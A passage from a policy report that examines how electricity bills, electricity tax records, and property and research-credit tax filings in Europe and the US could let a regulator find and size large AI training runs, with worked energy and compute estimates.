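| EU data center reporting | Owners and operators | 500 kW | National and EU totals | By May 15, 2028 |

By the spring of 2028, the run would have been over for about a year. The emergency survey of miners would have been much faster, since its monthly returns could have reached EIA during a three-month run.

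Even a prompt annual return would give only the year's total consumption, which doesn't show how the machines were used. A site that draws a steady 30 MW throughout 2027 uses about 263 GWh, whether its machines spend three months on a training run and nine on inference or all twelve on inference. More frequent returns would fix the delay, but if the draw stayed at 30 MW, monthly totals wouldn't distinguish the two cases either.

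Annual returns are more useful for ruling sites out. A data center that used less than 70 GWh in a year can't have hosted a complete run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s at 40 percent utilization. With chips that do twice as much computation per kilowatt-hour, the limit falls to 35 GWh, which is still an average load of 4 MW. A regulator with access to all 1,400 returns could set aside the sites below that limit and ask utilities for interval readings from the rest. Data center capacity changes much more slowly than workloads, so last year's list, with newly connected sites added, would remain a reasonable guide to where next year's runs could take place. Old returns could also support investigations of past runs.

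### Asking what the electricity was for

Some of this uncertainty would disappear if the forms included a direct question about training. Maksimov proposes that Congress direct EIA to require data centers to report how much electricity they use for computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and how much for training and inference. Like NERC's request for percentages by use, the proposal is meant to help energy planners.

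Companies themselves publish very little data on their data centers' energy use. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators of AI data centers, in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported figures for their data centers separately from the rest of the company. Amazon could publish a single figure covering its data centers, warehouses and grocery stores.

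Splitting the annual figures between training and other uses would make them considerably more informative. If the operator of the 263 GWh site declared that 40 percent went to training, the regulator would know that training used about 105 GWh, enough for one run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s but not for two. The regulator still wouldn't know whether the developer had done one large run or twenty small ones. To find out, it would need operators to report the energy used by the largest single run, which is more than grid planners need.

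EIA would also have to define training. Developers now improve many models through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces large numbers of answers and the developer adjusts its parameters based on the quality of those answers. Producing the answers is the same kind of computation as inference, and it can take up much of the run. Unless EIA specified on the form that this work counts as training, companies acting in good faith could report very different shares for the same activity, and a dishonest company could choose whichever definition suited it.

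A colocation landlord usually wouldn't know the split, and a tenant that rents out its accelerators might not either. EIA could require the landlord to name its tenants and then ask them for the split directly, though many of them have never filed an energy survey.

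## What electricity taxes record

An electricity excise is a tax on electricity supplied or used, usually at a fixed rate per kilowatt-hour. An error on a tax return changes what somebody owes, unlike most errors in energy surveys, and auditors can demand the invoices behind the reported figures. An AI regulator could learn more from these records if they show a data center separately rather than only as part of its supplier's total.

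### From the meter to the tax return

The EU's 2003 Energy Taxation Directive requires member states to tax electricity, with a minimum of 0.05 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for business use. Norway is outside the EU, but its tax works in much the same way. *Electrical power tax*, a guide from the Norwegian tax authority, Skatteetaten, describes each step.

A grid company owes the tax when it supplies power to a user. It recovers the tax through the user's bill and files a return every quarter. A data center that draws a steady 30 MW uses about 66 GWh in a quarter, so at the 2026 standard rate of 7.13 øre per kilowatt-hour, its grid company owes 4.7 million kroner. The grid company reports totals, with codes for power it supplied tax-free or at a reduced rate, so the return doesn't name the data center or separate its electricity from that of shops and offices.

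French returns have the same limitation. Customers who buy from a supplier don't file returns, even if they qualify for a reduced rate, according to the French tax authority's website, impots.gouv.fr. The codes in the site's *Accise sur l'électricité* (2025) sort electricity by the reason for an exemption, such as making mineral products, not by customer.

Electricity tax records contain data about a single customer when that customer claims a special rate. In Norway, the customer must give the grid company a declaration and supporting evidence every year, or pay the standard rate. The grid company checks the customer's industry code against the national business register. If one meter serves several uses, the customer also declares what percentage of the power went to each. In one of Skatteetaten's examples, an aluminum producer declares that 95 percent of its power went to electrolysis,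 which is exempt, and 5 percent to other uses, which are taxed at the reduced rate.

The grid company has to keep these declarations so that an auditor can trace each one to a customer and an invoice. Their accuracy still depends largely on the customer's honesty. Under an older French rule, published by the customs service (Douane), the customer certified to the supplier what the power was for, and owed the tax itself if it used the power for something else.

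An AI regulator with only the tax returns would have suppliers' totals. To get data on individual customers, it would need their declarations, most of which the grid company keeps unless an auditor asks for them. A data center that pays the standard rate has no reason to make one.

### The record that a Swedish tax break created

From 2017 until mid-2023, Sweden taxed electricity in data centers at about half an öre per kilowatt-hour instead of more than 30 öre. Johansson, Kriström and Falck (2023), in *Assessing the welfare effects of electricity tax exemptions in general equilibrium*, studied the 135 organizations that applied for this relief. They had company accounts going back to 2008, but they judged the official electricity figures for the sector too poor to use. Their figures for individual data centers come from the claim forms, so they begin in 2017, and nobody had collected the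 data they needed before the special rate.

To qualify for the tax relief, a site needed at least 0.1 MW of installed equipment, not counting cooling and ventilation. A company that used more than 10 GWh a year could register as a taxpayer, buy its electricity untaxed and claim the relief on its own return. Smaller users paid the tax and applied for a refund.

At first, a colocation provider that earned at least 75 percent of its revenue from data center services could claim the tax relief for the whole building. In September 2018 the tax agency clarified that the claimant had to control the equipment by owning, leasing or renting it. Many colocation landlords lost the relief and complained that it now favored large foreign companies. The new rule is better for AI oversight because it links the electricity to whoever controls the machines. But it might identify only a cloud company if the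 developer bought computing time without renting particular machines.

The claims covered between 755 and 980 GWh a year. Johansson and colleagues found that four data centers accounted for about 40 percent of the total, or roughly 83 GWh a year each on average. That is more than the 70 GWh needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s. A regulator with the same spreadsheet could have identified the few sites worth watching within minutes.

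But the spreadsheet was late and incomplete. Companies could claim relief up to three years after the year it covered. When the Swedish National Audit Office extracted the data for a 2022 report, 33 claimants had relief for 2020, and by the spring of 2023 there were 41. The Audit Office put Sweden's installed data center capacity in 2020 at 642 MW, while that year's claims amount to an average load of only 89 MW. Data centers rarely draw all the power they have equipment for, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many sites hadn't claimed.

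### Which special rates remain

Three Nordic countries have now withdrawn their special rates for data centers. The table compares them with the places that still offer a reduction.

| Place | Standard rate per kWh | Rate for data centers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 7.13 øre | Reduced from 2016 | Withdrawn in 2023 |
| Sweden | 36.0 öre | 0.6 öre at the end | Withdrawn July 1, 2023; smaller regional relief in the north |
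| Finland | 2.24 cents | 0.05 cents | Withdrawn July 1, 2026 |
| France | 2.09 cents | 1.2 cents; 1.0 proposed for 2026 | Available; stricter conditions due in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | About 0.8 pence | 92 percent discount | Available in return for efficiency targets |
| Ohio | 0.363 cents for large users | 0.257 cents, then 0.183 above 500 GWh a year | Available to any business that uses over 45 GWh |

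Finland's withdrawal adds about €5.8 million a year to the tax on a 30 MW data center. According to Regfollower, a tax news service, the government expected €47 million a year in extra revenue. That implies about 2,100 GWh of eligible electricity, a useful national figure that doesn't locate individual sites. IEA's *Lowering electricity tax level of class II* explains that the government had planned a tax credit for data centers that met certain criteria. The credit would have given operators a new reason to identify themselves. Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026) reported that the government dropped its plans for new support in September.

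In Finland, a customer's electricity tax category depends on its industry, not on how much electricity it uses, according to *Electricity tax*, a guide by the supplier Vaasan Sähkö. Data centers now belong to the general category, so suppliers no longer have a tax reason to record which customers are data centers. Registration with a public authority may give Finland another way to identify them. *Roadmap for Finnish data centres*, published by the state forestry enterprise Metsähallitus, includes such registration among the marks of a "high-value" project.

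Sweden still collects some data in the north, where Skatteverket, the tax agency, says data centers may qualify for a regional deduction. Skatteverket's *Skatt på el* lists the deduction as 9.6 öre per kilowatt-hour. A company that deducts more than €50,000 in a year must give Skatteverket extra statistical information. A data center passes that limit at about 6 GWh a year, an average load of 0.7 MW. Facebook's large site in Luleå is in this region.

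In France, an amendment to the 2026 finance bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, gave the data center rate as €12 per megawatt-hour, against a normal rate of €20.90. The government's bill proposed €10. Another Assemblée amendment described the bill as an increase from €0.50, so members disagreed about the existing rate. The reduction applies to use above 1 GWh a year. The Assemblée text ties it to the building's infrastructure, so the landlord is more likely to be the claimant than under Sweden's later rule.

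France also plans to make operators prove their efficiency. Uptime Institute's *France sets strict PUE and WUE thresholds as tax incentive* (2026) describes draft limits on power usage effectiveness and water use, which the government expected to take effect on January 1, 2027. To prove its power usage effectiveness, an operator needs a separate figure for the electricity its computing equipment uses, which an AI regulator would also want.

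Britain's Climate Change Levy is a tax on energy supplied to businesses and public bodies. Companies in some industries receive a discount if they sign a climate change agreement with efficiency targets, and the Environment Agency administers these agreements (techUK, *Climate Change Agreements (CCA) for Data Centres*). The data center scheme covers colocation sites but not those that a technology company runs only for itself. The sector must improve its energy performance by 14.5 percent between 2022 and the end of 2030 (techUK, *Data Centres Climate Change Agreement Target Periods 7*, 2025).

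The Environment Agency has to publish a list of the facilities that qualify, but its *Climate Change Agreements* (2026) withholds the addresses of data centers on security grounds, as it does for pig farms and poultry plants. The government therefore has the sites' addresses, but an inspector couldn't use the public list to find a building.

### Large users that file for themselves in Ohio

The United States has no general federal excise tax on electricity, so there is no national tax return to consult. Some states tax it, and Ohio's kilowatt-hour tax is particularly useful because the largest users may pay it directly to the state.

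The electric distribution company normally owes Ohio's excise tax on electricity, under the Ohio Revised Code's *Excise tax levied on electric distribution company*. A commercial or industrial customer that uses more than 45 million kilowatt-hours a year at one location may choose to calculate and pay the tax itself at a lower rate. A new site can qualify based on the tax commissioner's estimate of its consumption over the next 12 months. If the site then uses too little to qualify, the customer must repay the difference in tax.

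The threshold corresponds to a steady load of 5.1 MW. A site that hosted a complete run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s in one year would exceed it, although a site with chips twice as efficient could stay below it. A 100 MW data center running at full load would owe about $3.2 million a year through its distributor but less than $2 million if its operator filed directly, so the $500 annual registration fee is unlikely to deter the operator from doing so.

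The customer applies on Form KWH-3, renews every year for each qualifying meter or location, and files its returns on Form KWH-4. A 2001 version of the filing rules in the Ohio Revised Code required returns by the twentieth of each month. Monthly returns, unlike annual surveys, could reach a regulator during a three-month training run.

The distributor also lists its self-filing customers in a schedule to its own return, and state officials compare its figures with the customers' own. Officials must keep the forms and comparisons for four years, according to the State of Ohio's *Ohio Kilowatt Hour Reports, Supporting Schedules & Cross Checks*. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Failure to file return or pay tax, interest, or additional charge* (2025), if someone doesn't file or pay, the commissioner can issue an assessment based on "any information in the commissioner's possession".

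Ohio's files are better than Sweden's on timing and verification, but users other than data centers, such as steel mills, can file on the same form. The files also name the electricity purchaser, who may be a colocation landlord. Data centers with their own power plants may not be subject to the tax.

### Taxes on cryptocurrency mining

Governments have more experience taxing cryptocurrency mining than taxing AI. Kazakhstan began charging miners one tenge per kilowatt-hour in January 2022, and a year later it replaced the flat charge with rates that depended on the price and source of the electricity. Because the 2022 charge was flat, that year's collections of about 3 billion tenge imply about 3,000 GWh of declared use, or an average load of some 350 MW. In late 2021 the energy ministry had estimated that unregistered miners alone were drawing up to 1,200 MW. Many miners left the country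 or lost their power supply early in 2022, so the difference doesn't measure evasion. But officials still had to search for undeclared mines, and they shut down more than 100 that winter.

Russia legalized cryptocurrency mining in November 2024 and required companies and sole traders that mine to join a register at the Federal Tax Service. Individuals who use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month can mine without registering. Miners report the cryptocurrency they produce, and operators that host other people's machines have a separate register. An equivalent register for AI would include colocation operators as well as their tenants. Compliance was poor at first, and in June 2025 a deputy finance minister said only about 30 percent of miners had registered.

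The Biden administration proposed a US excise tax on cryptocurrency mining in 2023. It would have started at 10 percent of a miner's electricity costs and risen to 30 percent in the third year. Miners would have had to report how much electricity they used, what type it was, and its value if they bought it. Congress never passed the proposal. In October 2025, New York legislators proposed a state version with a rate that rose with consumption, reaching five cents per kilowatt-hour above 20 GWh a year.

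All of these taxes depend on telling mining apart from other computing, and Norway tried to do that within an ordinary electricity tax. Parliament decided in the 2019 budget that miners should lose the reduced rate while other data centers kept it. The tax directorate drafted rules, but respondents to the consultation objected that the rules would be hard to apply and might involve illegal state aid. Parliament reversed its decision in 2020, according to a letter from Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg in Stortinget's *Innst. 183 S (2025–2026)* (2026). In 2023 the government instead withdrew the reduced rate from all data centers. Computer Weekly's *Norway’s datacentre builders focus on energy efficiency* reported that the government argued it had no legal way to distinguish miners from the rest of the industry.

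AI training may be even harder to tax separately than Bitcoin mining, because training and inference often share the same accelerators. An auditor who inspected the machines might find nothing to contradict a false declaration. Norwegian companies already divide their electricity between electrolysis and lighting for tax purposes, but those uses need different equipment. Most Bitcoin miners also use specialized chips, and Norway still gave up on taxing mining separately.

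### Proposals to tax AI

Norway has also considered charging data centers more than other businesses. In 2026 members of parliament Grøthe, Gram and Pollestad proposed in *Representantforslag 105 S (2025–2026)* that the government study a higher electricity tax for data centers. Stoltenberg objected that there was no clear definition of a data center, that the tax might breach European state-aid rules, and that nobody had identified a market failure to justify it. In March the parliamentary finance committee declined to back the study. Most of its members preferred to manage data centers' demand for power through regulation.

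The committee's minority also wanted the government to review who owns data centers. That review might be more useful to an AI regulator than the tax, which would have applied to all the electricity data centers used without recording how much of it was used for AI.

A tax on the use of AI would be even less helpful for finding training runs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that the government might take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue each time a customer pays to use a model. Reporters called this a token tax. Its records would cover commercial inference but not training runs, which earn no revenue while under way.

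A tax office that taxed computation itself would face the same problem as an AI regulator, because it would have to rely on the developer's count of operations or on counters in the chips.

### Whether a tax is worth having for its data

A government could tax electricity used for training at 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour, the EU minimum for businesses. A developer would then owe about €35,000 for a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s. If the electricity cost five cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would add 1 percent to a €3.5 million bill. No developer would move a run abroad to avoid it, and the government would have legal grounds to require a tax return.

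Auditors look where they expect to recover money, so a tax this small gives them little reason to check the return. Proving that a company had described training as inference would cost far more than the €35,000 at stake. At 100 times the rate, the audit would pay for itself, but a developer could then save €3.5 million by lying or by training elsewhere. The government could have auditors check for safety reasons regardless of the revenue, but then a reporting duty with penalties would produce the same data without the tax.

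A tax break gives companies a better reason to come forward, but it is expensive. Sweden's tax break cost about 1 billion kronor in lost revenue over four years, or 5.4 million kronor for each approved annual claim. Sweden wanted investment and jobs rather than data, but Johansson and colleagues found no strong evidence that the benefits exceeded the costs. Their results also suggest that recipients used more electricity because of the relief. Large foreign companies benefited most. A government that wanted a list of data centers could require them to register instead.

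Using tax returns for surveillance could also make them less reliable. The US Supreme Court considered an extreme case in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968). Professional gamblers had to register for a federal wagering tax, and the tax authorities made the lists available to prosecutors. The court held that the privilege against self-incrimination protected a gambler who refused to register. Companies don't have that privilege, but an AI company could stop claiming optional tax reliefs. A 100 MW data center in Ohio would pay about $1.2 million more a year if it let its distributor file instead, which is little to a company that has spent billions of dollars on the site.

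Ohio's system suggests a cheaper way to get the data. A government with an electricity excise could require every site above a certain size to file its own monthly tax return, while keeping the rate it already pays, and have the supplier report the site's consumption separately. Companies would have some extra paperwork, but their tax bills wouldn't change and they would have no relief to give up. Like other electricity records, the returns wouldn't show whether a site had trained a model, and an AI regulator could see them only if tax secrecy law allowed it.

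## What business tax returns and audits can show

Utilities and electricity tax offices record how much electricity a company uses. Companies also file tax returns on the equipment they buy and the research they do, and an AI regulator could learn more from these returns about what a building contains and what it is for. The table shows when each record would reach a public authority if a company installed servers in Northern Virginia in June 2026 and trained a model on them that autumn.

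| Record | What the company declares | Filed with | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs entry | Type, value and origin of imported goods | US Customs and Border Protection | Around June 2026 |
| Sales-tax exemption report | Total spending on exempt equipment | State development agency | About October 2026 |
| County property return | Date, description and cost of each item | County tax office | By March 1, 2027 |
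| Depreciation schedule | Total cost of equipment put into use | Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | April to October 2027 |
| Research credit claim | Spending on the largest research projects | IRS | April to October 2027 |

### Customs entries and sales-tax certificates

Many AI servers reach American data centers from factories in Taiwan and Mexico. The importer must file an entry summary within ten working days of the goods' release, giving the tariff code, value, country of origin and usually the quantity of each type of goods. The tariff codes are broad, but prices help identify AI servers, because a server with eight accelerators costs several hundred thousand dollars, many times the price of an ordinary one. The invoice behind the entry also normally names the product. Customs entries are the earliest of these records, but they don't reliably show where the accelerators went, because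 the importer is often the manufacturer or a distributor and the delivery address may be a warehouse.

Buyers identify themselves more clearly when they claim a tax break. Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax if the operator signs an agreement with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), a state agency. The operator must normally invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs. According to VEDP's *Virginia Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Information Packet*, a colocation operator also gives the state a list of participating tenants. Each tenant signs its own agreement and receives its own certificate from the tax department, which it shows to vendors when it buys or leases equipment. The state therefore has these tenants' names, which don't appear in the utility's account with the landlord.

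The spending figures are less detailed. On VEDP's *Annual Performance Report*, a colocation operator enters a single total for the exempt equipment and software it and its tenants have bought. The total can include chillers, batteries and backup generators, and the form has no space for the number or model of chips. Reports for the year to June 2025 were due on October 1, according to Savage (2025), an official at the state tax department. On that schedule, a server bought in June is reported within about four months, but one bought in July is reported about fifteen months later.

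Operators reported $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software for that year, up from $21.7 billion the year before, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The department warned that nobody had independently validated the figures, and by law it can publish only aggregates. VEDP does check the final report of an operator's initial period, typically three years, against county tax records and can ask for invoices.

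### Property returns in Loudoun County

Virginia's counties tax the same servers every year as business property, and the returns they require are more detailed. In Northern Virginia's Loudoun County, data centers make up 71 percent of business property and pay 45 percent of all local taxes, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026).

By March 1, every business must declare the equipment it had in Loudoun County on January 1. The return must list each item's purchase date, description and original cost, according to the county's *Business Tangible Personal Property Registration*. A company that leases equipment must also give the lessor's name and address and the terms of the lease. Since 2026, data center companies have had to total their computer costs, including shipping and installation, by year of purchase for the latest year and the five before it, according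 to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*.

Loudoun taxes computers on a share of their original cost, which starts at 60 percent for those bought in the previous year and falls to 5 percent for the oldest, according to DMA, a tax consultancy. The tax rate is $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, and Blue Ridge Leader reported that it will stay there through 2027. A company that bought $1.3 billion of servers in 2026 would owe about $32 million on them in 2027.

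The asset list should show an AI regulator which accelerators a site contains, if the company describes them more precisely than "server". It doesn't show whether they were running, because the tax covers equipment "used or available for use" (Town of Middleburg, *Business Tangible Personal Property Tax*).

Loudoun's tax officials also collect some information about power. The county's assessors value data center buildings by the megawatt, according to Ryan's *Loudoun County Data Center Real Estate Assessment Values Set to Increase* (2024), so they need a capacity figure for each building. Colocation operators owe a business license tax on their gross receipts, and they usually charge tenants according to power use. An auditor who checks those receipts against a tenant's contract may therefore learn how much power the tenant has ordered.

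*Taxation of Data Centers* (Williams and Rivard, 2023), by two tax officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, describes the county's review of data centers, which began in 2021. The county requested contracts, tax returns and lists of occupants. Operators were very reluctant to provide them and cited their nondisclosure agreements. But Virginia law lets local tax officials demand records for the current year and the three before it, and Loudoun successfully summoned a large operator that owned several data centers.

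### Depreciation schedules

A company can deduct the cost of its servers on Form 4562, which it files with its annual federal return. The form gives totals for broad classes of property and doesn't list individual machines. Since 2025, companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the first year, so servers, generators and office furniture may all be reported as one figure. A corporate group that files a single return may also combine dozens of sites.

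The details are in the fixed-asset register, the company's own list of what it owns. A register normally gives each asset's cost, location and "placed in service" date, which is when the asset was ready for use. That date would help an AI regulator work out when a training run could have begun. However, the IRS sees the register only if an auditor asks for it.

### Research credit claims

The best tax evidence of what servers were used for comes from the federal research credit, which reduces a company's tax bill if its research spending exceeds a base amount. Companies claim it on Form 6765. For tax years beginning in 2026 or later, most claimants must complete the form's new Section G, which divides their spending by "business component". A business component is a product, process, piece of software or similar thing that the research is meant to create or improve, so an AI model could be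 one. According to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS R&D Credit Form Needs Better Fit With Taxpayer Expectations* (2026), the IRS was still evaluating the form's requirements in the spring, but Hehle (2026), in *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, confirmed in November that Section G becomes mandatory for 2026 returns.

Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), companies list their largest components until these cover 80 percent of research spending, up to 50 components. For each, they identify the legal entity that did the research and give separate amounts for wages, supplies, rented computers and outside contractors. An AI developer's return could therefore show, for example, that the developer spent $400 million in 2026 renting computers for one model.

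Many returns will show much less than that. A company can identify a component by a code instead of a name. It has to describe what it was trying to discover only if it claims the credit, or a larger credit, on an amended return (KPMG 2025). Servers that a developer owns don't count as supplies, because the credit excludes depreciable property. Rented computers count only if the developer is not their "operator or primary user", so a whole cluster that a developer rents for months may not count.

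Large companies have another way to avoid listing components in Section G. If a company's audited accounts state its research costs separately, it may qualify for a simplified method and enter most of its research spending as a single item. If that item covers at least 80 percent of the total, the company doesn't have to list any components. The largest AI developers are among the companies most likely to qualify.

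Electricity usually doesn't count as an expense for the research tax credit, except in research that needs extraordinary amounts of it, such as work with lasers. A developer that used this exception for a training run would have to prove how much electricity the run took, which is very close to what an AI regulator would want to know. But a developer might decide that the credit wasn't worth the trouble.

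British claims describe the research in more detail. Since August 2023, companies claiming research tax relief have had to tell HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, about their main projects, including the advance they sought and the technical uncertainties they faced. Companies can also now claim cloud computing costs, so a claim can link a described project to a computing bill.

### What an auditor may ask

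Section 7602 of the US Internal Revenue Code lets the IRS examine a company's records, summon the company or anyone else with relevant information, and question people under oath. If the recipient of a summons refuses to comply, the IRS has to ask a federal court to enforce it. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Supreme Court set four conditions for enforcement:

- The investigation has a legitimate purpose.
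- The information may be relevant to that purpose.
- The IRS doesn't already have the information.
- The IRS has followed the required administrative steps.

The IRS doesn't have to show probable cause to believe that the company has done anything wrong.

A research credit claim gives an auditor good reasons to ask about a training run. The credit covers only research done in the United States before commercial production begins, and the developer must show that the work was a process of experimentation. To check a claim for rented computers, the auditor could ask when the run began and ended, which cluster it used, how many accelerator-hours it took, and how the developer divided the bill between training and serving customers. The developer's job-scheduling logs would contain most of the answers. An AI regulator could estimate the size of the run from the accelerator-hours and the chip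 model. The auditor would find it much harder to justify questions about the AI model's dangerous capabilities, which don't affect the tax.

An audit opened only to learn about AI would fail *Powell*'s first condition, because section 7602 exists for checking returns and for determining and collecting tax. In *United States v. LaSalle National Bank* (1978), the Supreme Court said that the IRS may not become "an information-gathering agency for other departments". A company can't block a summons just by alleging such a motive, but under *United States v. Clarke* (2014) it may question IRS officials about their reasons if it can point to specific facts that plausibly suggest bad faith. A letter from an AI regulator asking for the audit might well be enough to allow that questioning. The regulator would have to wait for an audit the IRS had its own reasons to open, and would also need a law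 allowing the IRS to share the findings.

British rules are similar. Under Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008, an HMRC officer can inspect a company's business premises and send it an information notice demanding whatever is "reasonably required" to check its tax position. The officer normally needs the taxpayer's agreement or a tribunal's approval to get records from a third party, such as a cloud provider. Once the company has filed its return, HMRC usually needs an open enquiry into that return or reason to suspect underpayment to send it a notice. The details of a training run are relevant to the company's tax position if it has claimed relief for the run, but a general interest in AI would not justify a notice.

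### Checking $1.3 billion of servers against the power bill

An AI regulator with access to both equipment and electricity records could check one against the other. For example, a Loudoun return might list $1.3 billion of new servers at one site. At $40,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server, network and installation, that would buy 32,500 accelerators. If they are H100s, that is enough for a three-month run of 10²⁶ operations. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server and the cooling, the accelerators would need about 49 megawatts.

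The price is uncertain because buyers seldom disclose what they pay. H100 servers have typically cost about $30,000 to $40,000 per accelerator. In 2024 and 2025, analysts estimated that a rack with 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators cost $3 million to $4 million, or about $42,000 to $56,000 per accelerator before installation. A figure of $40,000 is therefore probably low for new equipment bought in 2026. The table shows how the result changes with the price and the power draw.

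| Installed cost per accelerator | Accelerators for $1.3 billion | Load at 1 kW each | Load at 1.5 kW each | Load at 2 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 43,300 | 43 MW | 65 MW | 87 MW |
| $40,000 | 32,500 | 33 MW | 49 MW | 65 MW |
| $60,000 | 21,700 | 22 MW | 33 MW | 43 MW |

The possible loads range from 22 to 87 MW, but the extremes are unlikely because newer accelerators tend to cost more and draw more power. H100s at $30,000 and 1 kilowatt each come to 43 MW, and so do Blackwell accelerators at $60,000 and 2 kilowatts each. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center contains about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. At that rate, $1.3 billion corresponds to 37 MW. A regulator can therefore estimate a site's megawatts from its spending more reliably than its number of accelerators.

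A load of 49 MW uses about 35 GWh in a 30-day month. The regulator should compare this with the increase in the site's consumption after the servers arrived, because older equipment uses power too. If monthly consumption rose by 30 GWh, the return and the bill are roughly consistent. If it rose by only 10 GWh, the company may not have switched on all the servers, or may be generating some of its own power. The $1.3 billion may also include storage and network equipment, which can cost more per kilowatt it draws.

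An increase of 65 GWh would be more interesting. The most likely explanation is that the site contains equipment owned by someone else, perhaps a tenant, which may or may not have filed its own return. If the tenant has not filed, the county has lost tax, so county officials have their own reason to find it.

Virginia may soon be able to make this comparison with its own tax records. In June 2026, its lawmakers passed a budget bill that keeps the sales-tax exemption and taxes data centers' electricity use, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). If the state collects the new tax site by site, it will have both spending and electricity-use figures for many of the same companies.

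### Rented chips, rebates and late audits

The comparison works best when one company owns the building, owns the servers and trains the model. Property returns, like utility accounts, don't name a developer that rents its accelerators from a cloud company. An auditor could, however, trace the rental payments in the developer's accounts.

Ownership is harder to trace in colocation data centers. Williams and Rivard report that tenants don't always register with the county. Some tenants also sublet part of their power allotment to another company, which puts its own equipment in the tenant's locked cage. Most of Loudoun's data center buildings belong to limited liability companies, and investors often buy the company instead of the building, so the owner on record stays the same. In many cases, officials could identify the new owner only by researching the mailing address for the property tax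 bill.

A declared cost may also differ from the market price. One large operator in Loudoun listed "rebates" on its return as assets with negative values. The county asked the state for guidance in October 2021, and ten months later the state answered that rebates may reduce an asset's original cost if they meet certain criteria. A 20 percent rebate on $1.3 billion of servers would reduce the estimate from 32,500 accelerators to 26,000, even though the building contained the same machines. The error could be larger for companies that design their own accelerators, as Google and Amazon do, if they record what the chips cost them rather than what Nvidia would charge.

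Virginia law lets counties value business computers by a percentage of their original cost or by another method that gives their fair market value, according to LegiScan's *VA HB828* (2018). That leaves room for dispute over how quickly servers lose value and how much tax is due. These disputes matter less to an AI regulator because the original cost remains on the return.

Federal audits may come too late to affect a training run. The IRS normally has three years from the filing of a return to assess more tax. If a developer finished a run in 2026 and filed in October 2027, the audit could continue until October 2030, when the model would probably already be retired. The auditors may also lack the expertise to interpret the records. The IRS employs engineers to review research claims, but it lost about a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its auditors have rarely needed to know how a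 developer schedules jobs on a cluster. A specialist might notice that a log described as inference looked like training, while a tax auditor would check only that the hours matched the bill.

### Why false returns are risky

Anyone who willfully signs a federal tax return that is false on a material point commits a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, even if the government loses no tax. Vendors' invoices, lenders' lists of equipment securing their loans, and lessors' tax returns may contradict the false figures.

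The taxes also give companies conflicting incentives. An owner that left half of the $1.3 billion off its Loudoun return would save about $16 million in the first year. If it left the same servers off its federal return to keep the two consistent, it would give up deductions worth about $137 million at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. The owner could instead report the full amount to the IRS and only half to the county. Prince William County (2026), Loudoun's neighbor, makes this harder by requiring businesses to attach Form 4562, where applicable, to an itemized list of their equipment. Comparing the two is less useful for a company with data centers in many places, because the federal form covers all of them. Prince William still has good reason to check, because it collected $123.9 million in tax on data centers' computer equipment for 2024, according to its *2024 Data Center Revenue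 Report* (2025).

The research credit gives developers a reason to declare training, since classifying more of their computing as research earns them a larger credit. A developer that wanted to conceal a run with $400 million of eligible computer rental might have to give up tens of millions of dollars in credit. It could instead claim the credit and list the model under an uninformative name, such as "Project 7".

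## Estimating computation from electricity use

An AI regulator can convert the kilowatt-hours on a site's electricity bills into computing operations with simple arithmetic, but it also needs three numbers about the chips and how the developer uses them, which the bills don't contain.

### The formula

Developers start from the other side. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a developer can work out the size of a run by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization. The energy of the same run is the number of chips multiplied by the time they ran and the power each one needs. Dividing the energy by the operations removes the number of chips and the time, which leaves:

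E = C × p ÷ (H × U)

- E is the energy the site uses for the run, in joules. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.
- C is the number of operations in the run.
- p is the facility power per accelerator, in watts. It includes each accelerator's share of the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.
- H is the accelerator's peak speed, in operations per second.
- U is utilization, as a fraction between 0 and 1.

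A run takes the same energy on 32,500 chips over 90 days as on 65,000 chips over 45 days, so the regulator needs to know which bills to add together but not how many chips took part.

A facility's power per chip is much higher than the chip's rated power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, and the research group Epoch AI, puts a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. In a large cluster, the figure rises to about 1,500 watts. The company xAI had about 150 MW of capacity for 100,000 H100s in Memphis, which is also about 1,500 watts per chip.

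Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a rule of thumb for estimating the power use of servers without a detailed data sheet. It multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to cover the other computing equipment, then by 1.2 for cooling and other overhead at the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 elsewhere. For an H100, that gives 1.46 kilowatts at the largest cloud companies and 1.7 elsewhere.

EPRI found that most large training runs achieve 30 to 40 percent utilization. This figure includes only the arithmetic that training requires. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. The repeated work uses electricity, but the European Commission does not count it.

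### A run of 10²⁶ operations

The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs 70 million chip-hours. Finishing the run in 90 days (2,160 hours) takes about 32,500 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they draw 49 MW and use 105 GWh in total.

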